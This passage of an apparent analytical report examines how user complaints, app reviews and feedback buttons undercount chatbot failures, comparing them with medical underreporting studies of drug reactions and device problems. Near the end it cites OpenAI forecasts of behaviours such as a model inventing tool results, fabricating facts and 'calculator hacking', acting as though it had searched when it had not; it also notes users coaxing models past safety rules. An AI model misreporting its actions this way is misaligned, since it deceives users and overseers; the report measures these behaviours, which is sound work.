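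Interface design can change how many noticed failures people report. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with six aids to giving feedback, and had 20 people do tasks in both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. If a company added such aids, the resulting increase in complaints would be stimulated reporting, meaning more reports without more failures.

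### Reading the next message

Since so few people press the feedback button, researchers have turned to *implicit feedback*, which is what users reveal about an answer without meaning to report it, such as by correcting the assistant, rephrasing a request or abandoning the conversation. These signals aren't user reports in the sense defined earlier, because a person who types "no, I meant the 2019 edition" is talking to the assistant and may not know that anyone else will read it.

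Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use four types of negative feedback from earlier work: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying it was wrong and supplying a correction, and asking for missing information. They labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare models.

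By this definition, 30 of the second messages in the 34 WildChat conversations contained feedback. Yet WildFeedback, a dataset that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite, found feedback in just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample left out single-message conversations, which can't contain feedback. The definition matters too, because Liu and colleagues count a request for more detail as negative feedback, though many people who ask for more detail were happy with what they got. Treating 30 in 34 as a failure rate would therefore count ordinary conversation as failure.

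Automatic detection adds its own errors. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the messages that human readers had marked as feedback. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69% of them. On whole conversations, it found 36%, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. So for every 1,000 real cases, it would flag about 590 messages, 360 of them correctly. The total would be 41% too low, even though the false alarms offset some of the misses.

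Google's sentiment method looks more accurate but has a similar weakness. The model classified pasted error messages as anger, so Nam and colleagues separated the developer's own words from the log. Two of them then checked 50 messages in each category, and their labels matched the model's for 85% of the negative messages, 69% of the positive ones and 75% of the neutral ones. The errors among neutral messages matter most because the model labelled about 27,000 messages as neutral. If a quarter of those expressed a reaction, the method missed about 6,700 reactions and found 2,900. The sample is small, so the true number missed could be well below that, but even a 10% error rate among the neutral messages would mean the method missed almost as many reactions as it found. The method also can't be used on conversations with a single message, which made up a third of the total.

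#### Complaints and answer quality

Even perfect detection of complaints would identify only displeasure, and Liu and colleagues argue that the signal is noisy for other reasons too. Their analysis rules out refusals as the main cause of complaints. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS data and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. But complaints in the LMSYS data tended to follow prompts of slightly lower quality than average, which suggests that some of the problems began with vague questions.

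Positive feedback has a worse problem, because users sometimes praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. The researchers found this when they read the prompts that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraged it to continue. Anyone who treated thanks as evidence of a good answer would count those exchanges as successes.

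Liu and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether complaints pick out the worst answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old prompts, then used a reward model, a program trained to score answers roughly as people would, to compare the new answers with the old. If complaints pointed to the worst answers, the newer model should have won more often on prompts that had drawn a complaint. In the LMSYS data, it won 86% of the comparisons on those prompts and 88% on random prompts, so the complaints added no visible information about which answers were bad. This isn't conclusive, because most of the old answers came from Vicuna-13B, a weak open model, so nearly all of them were easy to beat. A reward model also doesn't check facts.

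Models trained on improved answers to the prompts users complained about did better than models trained on random prompts in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but worse in all four on a harder benchmark.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), however, finds that users' comments are valuable once someone recognizes them as feedback. In its tests, language models tried to improve flawed answers with and without the user's comment. On 1,000 samples of natural data, a large model fixed the user's problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The two papers are compatible, because a developer can learn from a comment what that user wanted, which a model often can't guess, even though the number of comments is a poor guide to the number of bad answers.

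### Downvotes on correct answers

Very few researchers have checked what share of thumbs-downs mark real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) comes closest. It describes a deployed system that writes review comments on research papers. Users downvoted 283 comments, and the researchers had an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each one alongside the paper and sort it into one of six categories.

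The largest category was false positives, in which the system criticised something that wasn't a problem. These made up 33.9% of the downvotes after the researchers removed one paper whose user had cast 41 of the 283. Most of the other downvoted comments were nitpicks or demands for too much extra work. A few were correct and important. The people who uploaded the papers may well have written them, and authors sometimes dislike accurate criticism of their work.

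About two-thirds of the downvotes would therefore mislead a company that wanted to know how often its reviewer gets things wrong. If the company counts nitpicks as failures because nobody asked for them, the share of valid downvotes is much higher. The confirmed share depends on the definition of failure as much as on the users. It also depends on the judge, which was not given the users' reasons. The researchers read 26 of the comments and agreed with the judge on 23. All three disagreements were about whether a correct comment was trivial or substantive.

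The heavy downvoter supplied 14% of the total, so reports aren't independent of one another. Such people would matter less in a larger product, but with only a couple of hundred ratings, as in Google's sample, a handful of them could change the results. It helps to count the people who complain as well as the complaints.

Users also complain about things other than errors. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. *What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analysed reviews of 292 apps with AI features and found that the complaints centred on prices, limited language support, and failures in scanning, recognition and maths. Complaints about price don't indicate model failures. The paper also cites an estimate that only about 35% of app reviews are informative.

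### App reviews and the 1.75%

The 1.75% that Massenon and colleagues published, as described earlier, is 350 confirmed hallucination complaints divided by 20,000 pre-selected reviews, of which they read only 1,000. Whether that makes any sense depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000, and the paper gives two incompatible accounts. In one passage, they sort the candidates by type of app and draw reviews at random from each type. In another, an algorithm scores all 20,000 and they take the top 1,000. The two accounts lead to very different results:

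| | Top-ranked 1,000 | Random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination complaints among the 20,000 | at least 350 | about 7,000 |
| Share of the 20,000 | at least 1.75% | about 35% |
| Share of all 3 million reviews | at least 0.01% | at least 0.23% |

If the researchers read the top-ranked reviews, 1.75% is a minimum. If they read a random sample, it is wrong, and the correct figure for the candidates is twenty times higher. Both entries in the last row are minimums, because the keyword filters will have excluded complaints with unusual wording.

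The paper's test of its algorithm fits a random sample better than a prioritised one. Massenon and colleagues report that 65% of the reviews the algorithm flagged were real complaints and that it caught 78% of the real complaints among the 1,000. With 350 real complaints, that means it flagged about 420 reviews and passed over 580, which would be odd if it had already prioritised all 1,000. However, the results section describes the 1,000 as reviews that the algorithm had prioritised, and the numbers can't settle which account is right.

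The choice also affects a finding that does not seem to depend on a denominator. Reviews with confirmed hallucination complaints averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI without such a complaint. But the algorithm gave extra points to reviews with one or two stars and to reviews with angry wording. If it selected the 1,000 reviews, its scoring caused part of that gap.

"Confirmed" also has a weaker meaning here than in the reporting chain. The two researchers confirmed that a review described a hallucination. They couldn't see the conversation, so they couldn't check whether the app or the reviewer had got the facts wrong.

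The number of reviews counted as AI-related depends heavily on the filter. Chhetri and colleagues dropped very short and non-English reviews, then used a language model to find those that discuss AI features. It kept 894,000 of 2.2 million, or 41%. Massenon and colleagues used keywords such as "bot" and "generated", which kept about 350,000 of 3 million, or 12%. The apps differ, so the comparison is rough, but any percentage "of AI-related reviews" could triple or shrink by two-thirds depending on the filter.

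### Asking people to report

People give far more feedback when somebody asks for it. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants used an AI agent to analyse genetic data and were asked to submit feedback on each completed analysis. They sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, and the lowest rate for any participant was 67%. The true coverage was probably higher, because one analysis could take several conversations. The overall rate is more than 40 times that of Google's developers, who rated something in 2% of their conversations. However, the 11 participants knew that researchers were waiting for their comments, so no consumer product could expect a rate close to this.

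Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, tried something between the two. They built a browser extension with a short form for reporting on a ChatGPT conversation. The user describes the interaction, its purpose and how it went, links to the conversation, and gives a rating from 1 to 5. Twenty-six college students used it for two weeks, with a chance to win a $50 gift card. The researchers encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day, good or bad, which would have produced at least 364 reports. The students sent 206, 194 of them with a transcript the researchers could read.

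Two researchers coded each conversation, and counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that they hadn't reached their goal. They found 45 failures among the 194 conversations, or 23%. The failed conversations had an average rating of 3.02, about the middle of the scale, and the others averaged 4.54. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or a 2. If students press thumbs-down when they would give one or two stars, the button would have recorded at most 12 of the 45 failures, even if students had rated every conversation. In one case, a student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and noted that the answers weren't accurate "about 10% of the time".

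Factual errors received the mildest ratings of any common type of failure. The seven conversations with a factual error averaged 3.57, while the 15 in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request averaged 2.80. Ojewale and colleagues think some users only partly detected the errors, and they treat seven as a lower bound on the number of conversations with one.

These reports also allow a rough test of follow-up messages as an implicit sign of failure. Conversations in which the student sent a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single message. Treating every conversation with a follow-up as a failure would catch about 36 of the 45 failures, but it would also flag 83 conversations that went fine. Follow-ups are therefore useful for choosing which conversations to read, but counting them as failures would give a failure rate of 61% instead of 23%.

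The 23% isn't ChatGPT's failure rate for these students either, because they chose which interactions to submit. The instructions asked for interactions worth reflecting on, and students probably didn't bother to fill out the form for forgettable successes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a mode that automatically records a random fraction of conversations, so that researchers could compare the failure rate in that sample with the rate among the conversations people choose to report.

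## Measured underreporting of drug reactions and device failures

Medical researchers have long made the kind of comparison that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for chatbots. They pick a defined group of patients, look for every harmful event in it, and check how many of those events were reported. The reporting fraction is the number of events reported divided by the number found.

For medicines, the relevant events are *adverse drug reactions*, which are harmful, unintended responses to a drug at normal doses. Hospital researchers usually count *adverse events*, which are injuries that result from medical care, such as an infected wound. Dividing the number of events that occurred by the number reported gives a meaningful multiplier only if both counts cover the same events. The multipliers in this section run from 1.4 to about 28,000, partly because some of them compare counts of different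 events.

### Searching patient records

*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a review of patient records in Linköping, Sweden. Every month from 2009 to 2012, nurses checked 20 randomly selected records for signs that care had injured the patient, spending at most 20 minutes on each. A physician then reviewed the cases and decided with the nurses whether an adverse event had occurred.

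They used the *Global Trigger Tool*, a method for searching records that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States developed. A trigger is a clue, such as an order to stop a medicine, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. It doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but it shows the reviewer where to read more closely. The method can find an injury from care even if nobody on the ward thought of it as one.

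The 960 records contained 271 adverse events. The researchers searched the hospital's voluntary reporting system for each event by its date or the patient's date of birth, and found reports of 17, or 6.3%. That is about 16 events for every one reported. With so few matches, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 4% to 10%, or 10 to 25 events per report. The search may also have missed a few reports because some lack patient details.

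Comparing totals instead of looking up each event would have given a reporting rate eleven times as high. Over the same four years, staff filed 24,834 reports, and the hospital had 128,100 admissions of the kind the researchers sampled. At the sample's rate of 271 adverse events per 960 admissions, those admissions would have produced about 36,000 events, which would put the reporting rate at 69%. But the reporting system also accepts near misses and other incidents in which nobody was hurt, so most of the reports probably weren't about the injuries the reviewers were counting. A company makes the same mistake if it divides all its thumbs-downs by its estimated number of failures.

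Voluntary reporting did worse at American hospitals with strong safety programmes. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events, using the records of 795 patients admitted to three large hospitals in October 2004. The trigger tool found 354 adverse events. A federal agency's automated checks on billing and discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems recorded 4.

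The four reports cover 1% of the combined 393 events, which gives a multiplier of about 98. With so few reports, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 360. Two of the reports concerned permanent injuries and two concerned longer hospital stays. None concerned a death, although the trigger tool found four deaths. At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything on file about the same patients and found that the voluntary system had a sensitivity of zero, so no multiplier can be calculated for that hospital.

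The total of 393 is the sum of 354, 35 and 4, so either no two methods found the same event or some events were counted twice. If the methods never overlapped, the trigger tool missed all four events that staff had reported, which would mean that even a thorough search doesn't find everything. According to the more detailed review, the tool found 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an event. Several of the researchers worked at the institute that developed the tool.

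Other hospital comparisons fall between the Swedish and American results. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a trigger search detected 37 times as many events as the hospital's spontaneous reports did. A 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the events that triggers find, so triggers find about 25 times as many.

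The count of events is uncertain. Classen and colleagues used the same definition of harm as the Swedish team but found at least one event in 33.2% of admissions, against 20.5% in Linköping. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, note that published rates vary widely. Some of the variation must come from differences between patients, but reviewers also disagree. Across the studies that the Estonian paper cites, Cohen's kappa between reviewers averaged 0.65. If a stricter team in Linköping had rejected half of the 271 events but kept all 17 of the reported ones, the ratio of events to reports would have dropped from 16 to 8.

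### Two eye medicines

Many drug researchers can't look up individual events, so they compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. All five researchers worked for the company that collects the safety reports on both products.

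For the spontaneous reports, the researchers counted the reactions that people in Latin America and the Caribbean had reported to the company between January 2017 and July 2022, then divided the count by the number of daily doses sold. For the active study, the company telephoned patients in Peru up to three times over one or two months and asked about reactions. The researchers assumed that every patient took one daily dose on each day of the study.

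| | Glaucoma medicine | Artificial tears |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneously reported reactions | 75 | 26 |
| Daily doses sold | 195,334,179 | 133,029,769 |
| Reported reactions per 10,000 doses | 0.00384 | 0.00195 |
| Patients followed by telephone | 246 for 60 days | 212 for 30 days |
| Daily doses taken, by assumption | 14,760 | 6,360 |
| Reactions found by telephone | 94 | 35 |
| Found reactions per 10,000 doses | 63.69 | 55.03 |
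| Reporting fraction | 0.0060% | 0.0036% |
| Multiplier | about 16,600 | about 28,200 |

These multipliers are more than a hundred times any of the hospital ones. People probably report stinging eyes less often than hospital staff report injuries, but the calculation also combines mismatched data. The spontaneous reports on the glaucoma medicine came from countries other than Peru, where the telephone study took place, and Contreras-Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that patients may not have used every dose the company sold.

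A bigger problem may be the length of treatment. Glaucoma patients often use drops for years, whereas the telephone study covered two months. If the drops irritate a patient's eyes only in the first 60 days and a typical patient continues for five years, reactions per dose over the whole treatment would be about a thirtieth of the rate in the telephone study. The multiplier would then fall from 16,600 to about 550. This assumption is plausible, but nobody knows how close it is to the truth.

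The data do support a comparison between kinds of reaction, which doesn't depend on the number of doses. For the glaucoma medicine, eye irritation accounted for 76 of the 94 reactions in the telephone study and only 19 of the 75 spontaneous reports. All other reactions together accounted for 18 in the study and 56 in the reports. Whatever the correct dose counts are, the multiplier for irritation is about 12 times the multiplier for everything else:

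(76 / 19) ÷ (18 / 56) ≈ 12

This assumes only that patients in Peru had roughly the same mix of reactions as patients elsewhere. The invented company's multipliers for misread questions and factual errors differed by the same factor.

All 94 reactions in the telephone study were mild, whereas 16 of the 75 spontaneous reports described moderate reactions and 2 described severe ones. A study of 246 patients is too small to find rare, severe reactions, so it can provide an underreporting multiplier for mild reactions such as sore eyes, but not for the reactions that would most worry a regulator. An audit of a few hundred chatbot answers has the same limitation. It can measure how often the assistant misreads a question, but it will almost certainly contain no case in which the assistant encourages a delusion.

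### The 94% median

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) is the best-known summary of such studies. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries that compared intensive data collection with spontaneous reports to a local, regional or national system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

| Studies | Median underreporting rate | Multiplier |
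|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 94% | 17 |
| All 37, lower quartile | 82% | 6 |
| All 37, upper quartile | 98% | 50 |
| General practice, all reactions | 95% | 20 |
| General practice, more serious or severe reactions | 80% | 5 |
| Hospitals, more serious or severe reactions | 95% | 20 |
| Specific serious or severe reactions to specific drugs | 85% | 7 |

Percentages make the studies look more alike than they are. Between 82% and 83% underreporting, the multiplier for converting reports to actual events rises only from 5.6 to 5.9, but between 98% and 99% it doubles from 50 to 100. A quarter of the estimates are 98% or higher, so small differences among them mean large differences in the number of missing reports.

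People who cite the 94% median often leave out the range, and some change the figure's meaning. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, write that the review confirmed underreporting rates "as high as 94%", which makes the median a maximum. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, treat it as a minimum, writing that health professionals do not report "more than 94%" of reactions. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, cite the figure correctly and include the range.

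The single number also fails badly as a correction factor. Aung and colleagues describe a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal drug reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and the national reporting programme received reports of about 27 (4%). They also describe a study at one Australian centre, where 58 of 81 cases of severe skin reactions (71.6%) were reported. Multiplying the number of reports by 17 gives about 460 cases in Canada, a third too few, and about 990 in Australia, twelve times the actual number. For the 75 reports on the glaucoma medicine, the same multiplier gives about 1,300 reactions, while the company's own calculation implies 1.2 million.

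### Seriousness

People sometimes report serious events at a higher rate. In general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for both.

Seriousness also doesn't explain why Australian reports covered 71.6% of severe skin reactions while Canadian reports covered 4% of toxic epidermal necrolysis, since both studies concern severe reactions. The destination of the reports may explain more. The Canadian figure counts only those that reached the national programme. Aung and colleagues don't say who received the Australian ones. For another Australian study, they say that doctors reported 43.7% of 222 cases of anaphylaxis from antimicrobial drugs to their own hospitals' reporting systems. A report made within a hospital has fewer chances to get lost than one sent to a national programme. A centre that publishes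 research on severe skin reactions may also be unusually careful about reporting them.

*Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British spontaneous reports with hospital statistics for 20 types of reaction between 1996 and 2000. It considered only reactions that led to hospital admission, so all were fairly serious. Even so, the ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0% to 130%, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%.

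A reporting fraction can't exceed 100%. For some reactions, the hospital statistics evidently missed cases that doctors had reported, perhaps because the staff who coded the admission hadn't recorded the drug as the cause. A ratio of 130% is obviously impossible, but if the hospital statistics missed half the cases, a true fraction of 30% would appear as a plausible 60%, and you couldn't detect the error from the calculation.

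### Reports that stop on the way

A reported problem can still be missing from the national figures. In Ho, a municipality in Ghana, Buabeng and colleagues found about 1,230 suspected drug reactions that health workers had recorded between 2015 and 2019. About 3% had reached the national centre that assesses them. Four of the others had stayed at the clinics. The remaining 1,188, which came from public health campaigns such as school deworming, had reached the municipal health office, but it hadn't forwarded them.

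Most health workers in Ho who were supposed to report had therefore done so, at least for the reactions on record. Training them to report more would have added to the reports that the municipal office had not passed on. If the office had forwarded every report, Ho would have met the international target of 200 reports per million people in every year of the study. Complaints to a business that builds on someone else's language model can also stop at its help desk and never reach the model's developer.

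The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, traced this loss for medical devices. Chelimsky (1987) explained the method to a congressional subcommittee in *Medical Devices*. GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about ten kinds of device, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines, and asked staff to describe a significant problem from 1984. If staff had told an outside organisation, GAO asked that organisation whom it had told, and continued until it reached the FDA or could follow the report no further.

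| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff described a problem | 1,175 |
| The hospital told any outside organisation | 593 (about half) |
| Manufacturers had a record in their central files | 12% |
| The FDA had a record | under 1% |

Hospitals therefore had more than 100 problems for every one reported to the regulator. Reports got lost at several points. Hospitals made 83% of their reports by word of mouth, and over half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to a regional office. Some went to independent distributors, who had no obligation to forward them.

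Hospitals were less likely to report a device problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and one of the unreported problems involved a death. The reason is unclear from Chelimsky's testimony, though fear of blame is an obvious possibility. A warranty, service contract or exchange agreement nearly doubled the reporting rate. Hospitals apparently reported most readily when they could get the device fixed or replaced.

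GAO's 1% figure applies only to a selected set of device problems. GAO chose devices that a panel of experts considered troublesome, so that it would have enough problems to trace, and asked each hospital for only one significant problem. It also started with problems that staff had noticed and remembered, so it measured r and every later step in the reporting chain but left out d. The true loss from failure to regulator was therefore larger. Trigger-tool studies start earlier in the chain, with injuries that reviewers found in the records, so their multipliers can't be compared directly with GAO's, even when both are around 100.

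Legal reporting requirements have helped less than one might expect. From December 1984, the FDA required device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA had expected to report did so in any given year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO could not work out how many had broken the rule. Hospitals had no such duty and rarely reported, so in 1990 Congress extended the requirement to hospitals, nursing homes and distributors (GAO, *Medical Device Reporting*).

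GAO's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) recommended that the FDA explore a voluntary scheme in which a representative sample of hospitals would report problems to manufacturers. Such a sample can give a rate, which a larger number of reports from everywhere cannot. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that hospitals had been reluctant to join a similar effort in 1980, and GAO's record of the report lists the recommendation as not implemented.

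### Why doctors and patients don't report

The most common reasons doctors give for not reporting a drug reaction are understandable. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 75.6% of physicians gave as a reason that the reaction was already well known, 71.1% that it was trivial and 66.3% that they weren't sure the drug had caused it, but 81.1% said they would probably report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug.

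If the purpose of reporting is to discover new dangers, doctors are right to skip the thousandth case of a familiar side effect, but anyone counting reactions needs that case as much as the first. The reports on the two eye medicines also skewed toward unexpected reactions. For the glaucoma medicine, 19 of the 75 spontaneous reports described reactions that weren't in the product information, compared with 3 of the 94 reactions in the telephone study. Chatbot users may likewise be less inclined to complain about an invented citation once everyone knows that language models produce them.

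Patients have different reasons for not reporting. Costa and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and grouped the answers under headings that drug-safety researchers have used since the 1970s. The most frequent was "ignorance", which appeared in 10 studies, with shares between 10.8% and 72.6%. The next most frequent were "complacency", mostly the belief that only safe drugs reach the market, and "lethargy", which covers finding reporting too much work, putting it off and forgetting. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, while others had got better or had heard nothing back about an earlier report.

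"Ignorance" in this scheme covers both not recognising a reaction and not knowing that one can report it. These problems occur at different steps of the reporting chain and need different remedies. A better leaflet about side effects could help people realise that their headache came from the tablets, but those who already know this and have never heard of the reporting system need something else, such as a visible reporting button.

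Lack of awareness affects professionals too. In the GAO survey, slightly more than half of the health-care workers didn't know about the FDA's programme for reporting device problems, despite several publicity efforts. In the Ho study, 43.9% of the health workers knew the reporting system and its channel. The inexperienced chatbot users whom Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed had the same problem.

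The people who report aren't a random sample of patients. In the three studies that found an effect of education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Older people were more likely to report in two studies, and younger people in one.

### When reports rise and reactions don't

A multiplier can quickly go out of date. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided the number of reports each year by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription. The rate more than doubled within a year, from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018.

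Reports of drug reactions in Germany doubled because reporting changed, not because medicines became twice as dangerous. A European directive required drug companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database, with a transition period that ended in November 2017. Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients every year from 2012 to 2020, while non-serious reports rose from about 4,800 in 2012 to about 52,000 in 2020. Most of the extra reports came from consumers. Dubrall and colleagues think other changes also contributed, such as a request in package leaflets, from 2013, that patients report reactions.

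Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, found a similar jump in reports about children, which almost doubled between 2017 and 2018. The two German authorities had forwarded 85.9% of these reports up to the end of 2017 but only 25.7% in 2018, so companies were evidently sending most of them directly by then.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate of reactions in Germany was 100 per 10,000 patients in both 2017 and 2018. The multiplier measured in 2017 would have been about 18. Applying it to the 2018 reports would have given an estimate of 220 per 10,000, falsely suggesting that reactions had more than doubled. Dubrall and colleagues conclude that most older studies of underreporting are probably out of date, which would include many of the 37 studies behind the 94% figure.

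The German jump resembles stimulated reporting, but much of it probably consists of reports that people were already making and companies weren't forwarding. An AI company could cause a similar jump by connecting its help desk to the database that holds its thumbs-down ratings. Outside events can also reduce reporting. The rate of serious reports dropped to 2.5 per 10,000 patients in 2021, and Dubrall and colleagues mention that doctors had less time during the pandemic and that patients may have visited them less.

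Separating serious from non-serious reports would have shown the cause within minutes, and is worth doing before trusting any trend. It isn't a complete safeguard, because the rate of serious reports could stay flat if a decrease in reporting offset an increase in reactions.

Drug-safety researchers use the term *Weber effect* for a proposed pattern in which reports about a new drug peak soon after launch and then decline, even if patients' risk stays the same. Doctors might watch a new drug closely and lose interest once its side effects are familiar. The German figures can't test this, because they combine drugs of all ages. If something similar happens with language models, comparing a new model's first month with an old model's twentieth would make the new one look worse than it is. A company should check that its own reports have an early peak before correcting for one. Even then, the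 peak could mean that the model really was worse at first and improved with updates.

### Applying this to language models

The multipliers from medicine don't carry over to language models. Google's developers rated at most about 8% of the failures they seemed to have noticed, which is close to the 6.3% of adverse events that staff in Linköping reported. But the 8% excludes failures the developers missed, whereas the Swedish reviewers counted injuries whether or not anyone had recognised them. Including the missed failures would lower Google's figure.

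More than one person usually has a chance to notice a drug reaction. The patient feels ill, a doctor or pharmacist may hear about it, and medical records document the treatment. A chatbot's wrong answer may have only one reader, who believes it. That reader has no professional duty to report it, and the company usually has no legal duty to report an ordinary wrong answer. The experience with device manufacturers suggests that a legal duty alone wouldn't solve the problem, but hospitals and doctors at least have someone whose job includes reporting.

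The trigger tool relies on marks in the medical record, such as an abnormal blood test, that appear whether or not the patient suspects the medicine. In a chat log, corrections and complaints depend on what the user noticed. Better triggers would be independent of the user, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, code that fails to run, or two answers in one conversation that contradict each other. A reviewer would still have to check each flagged conversation, and many false statements would set off none of these triggers.

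An AI company has some advantages over a hospital or a drug maker in measuring underreporting. It knows how many answers its model gave, so it doesn't have to guess the total, as Contreras-Salinas and colleagues did with the doses patients had taken. Each thumbs-down is also attached to a particular answer, so the company doesn't have to search for matching reports by date, as the Swedish researchers did. If the company keeps its logs and its users' privacy settings allow it, its counts of answers and thumbs-downs can cover exactly the same events.

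Copying the Swedish method would still take a lot of work. To find 17 reported failures by reading random answers, the invented company would have to find about 272 failures in all. With 3.2% of answers wrong, it would have to check 8,500 answers. If the multiplier were 400, as the lowest estimate from Google's logs implied, it would have to check more than 210,000. It would take less work to review the reports separately, since the company already has them, and to use a much smaller random sample only to estimate how many answers were wrong.

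## Measuring failures directly in samples of real conversations

A company can estimate its failure rate without complaints by checking a random sample of answers, which is active surveillance applied to language models. Suppose the invented company checks 2,000 of its 1,000,000 answers. If the true failure rate is 3.2%, it should find about 64 failures, and 95% of such samples would give an estimate between roughly 2.4% and 4.0%. A random sample of 2,000 would be almost as precise for a company that gave a billion answers.

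Each answer in a sample still has to be labeled as a failure or not. People do this slowly, so studies of large samples usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels other models' outputs. The studies of WildChat and Claude conversations described earlier both used one.

### Regenerating conversations with a new model

Sampling real conversations normally can't give a failure rate for a model that nobody has used yet, so OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, describes the method. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It deleted the assistant's last answer in each, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and labelled the new answers automatically. It used the share of bad answers in this sample as its forecast for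 all traffic.

OpenAI estimated in this way that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers, or one in 1,800, would potentially violate its harassment policy. The estimate leaves out the further safeguards OpenAI runs around the model, so the company expects a lower rate in actual use.

The company also warned that the method was experimental and that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". It detected the bias by having GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in GPT-5.4's own conversations. The resulting rates differed from those in real use, which a perfect procedure would have reproduced.

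OpenAI researchers published a fuller test in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million conversations to compare forecasts with what happened after release, for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the results. These are five of the 20, as rates per 100,000 answers:

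| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 behaviours, regenerating conversations was no better overall than that assumption, and it helped mostly when behaviour changed a lot, as with the invented tool results. The forecast was closer than the assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. OpenAI's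 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error across several models of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A company that samples answers from a model already in use avoids this problem because it doesn't regenerate the answers.

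For the typical behaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a failure rate is hard to interpret without a date.

One limit of the test is that the same type of judge, a GPT-5 model, labelled both the regenerated answers and the real ones. If it flags harmless answers as harassment, it does so in both sets, and the forecast can look accurate while the predicted and measured rates are both too high.

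### From 56 to 8.6 per 100,000

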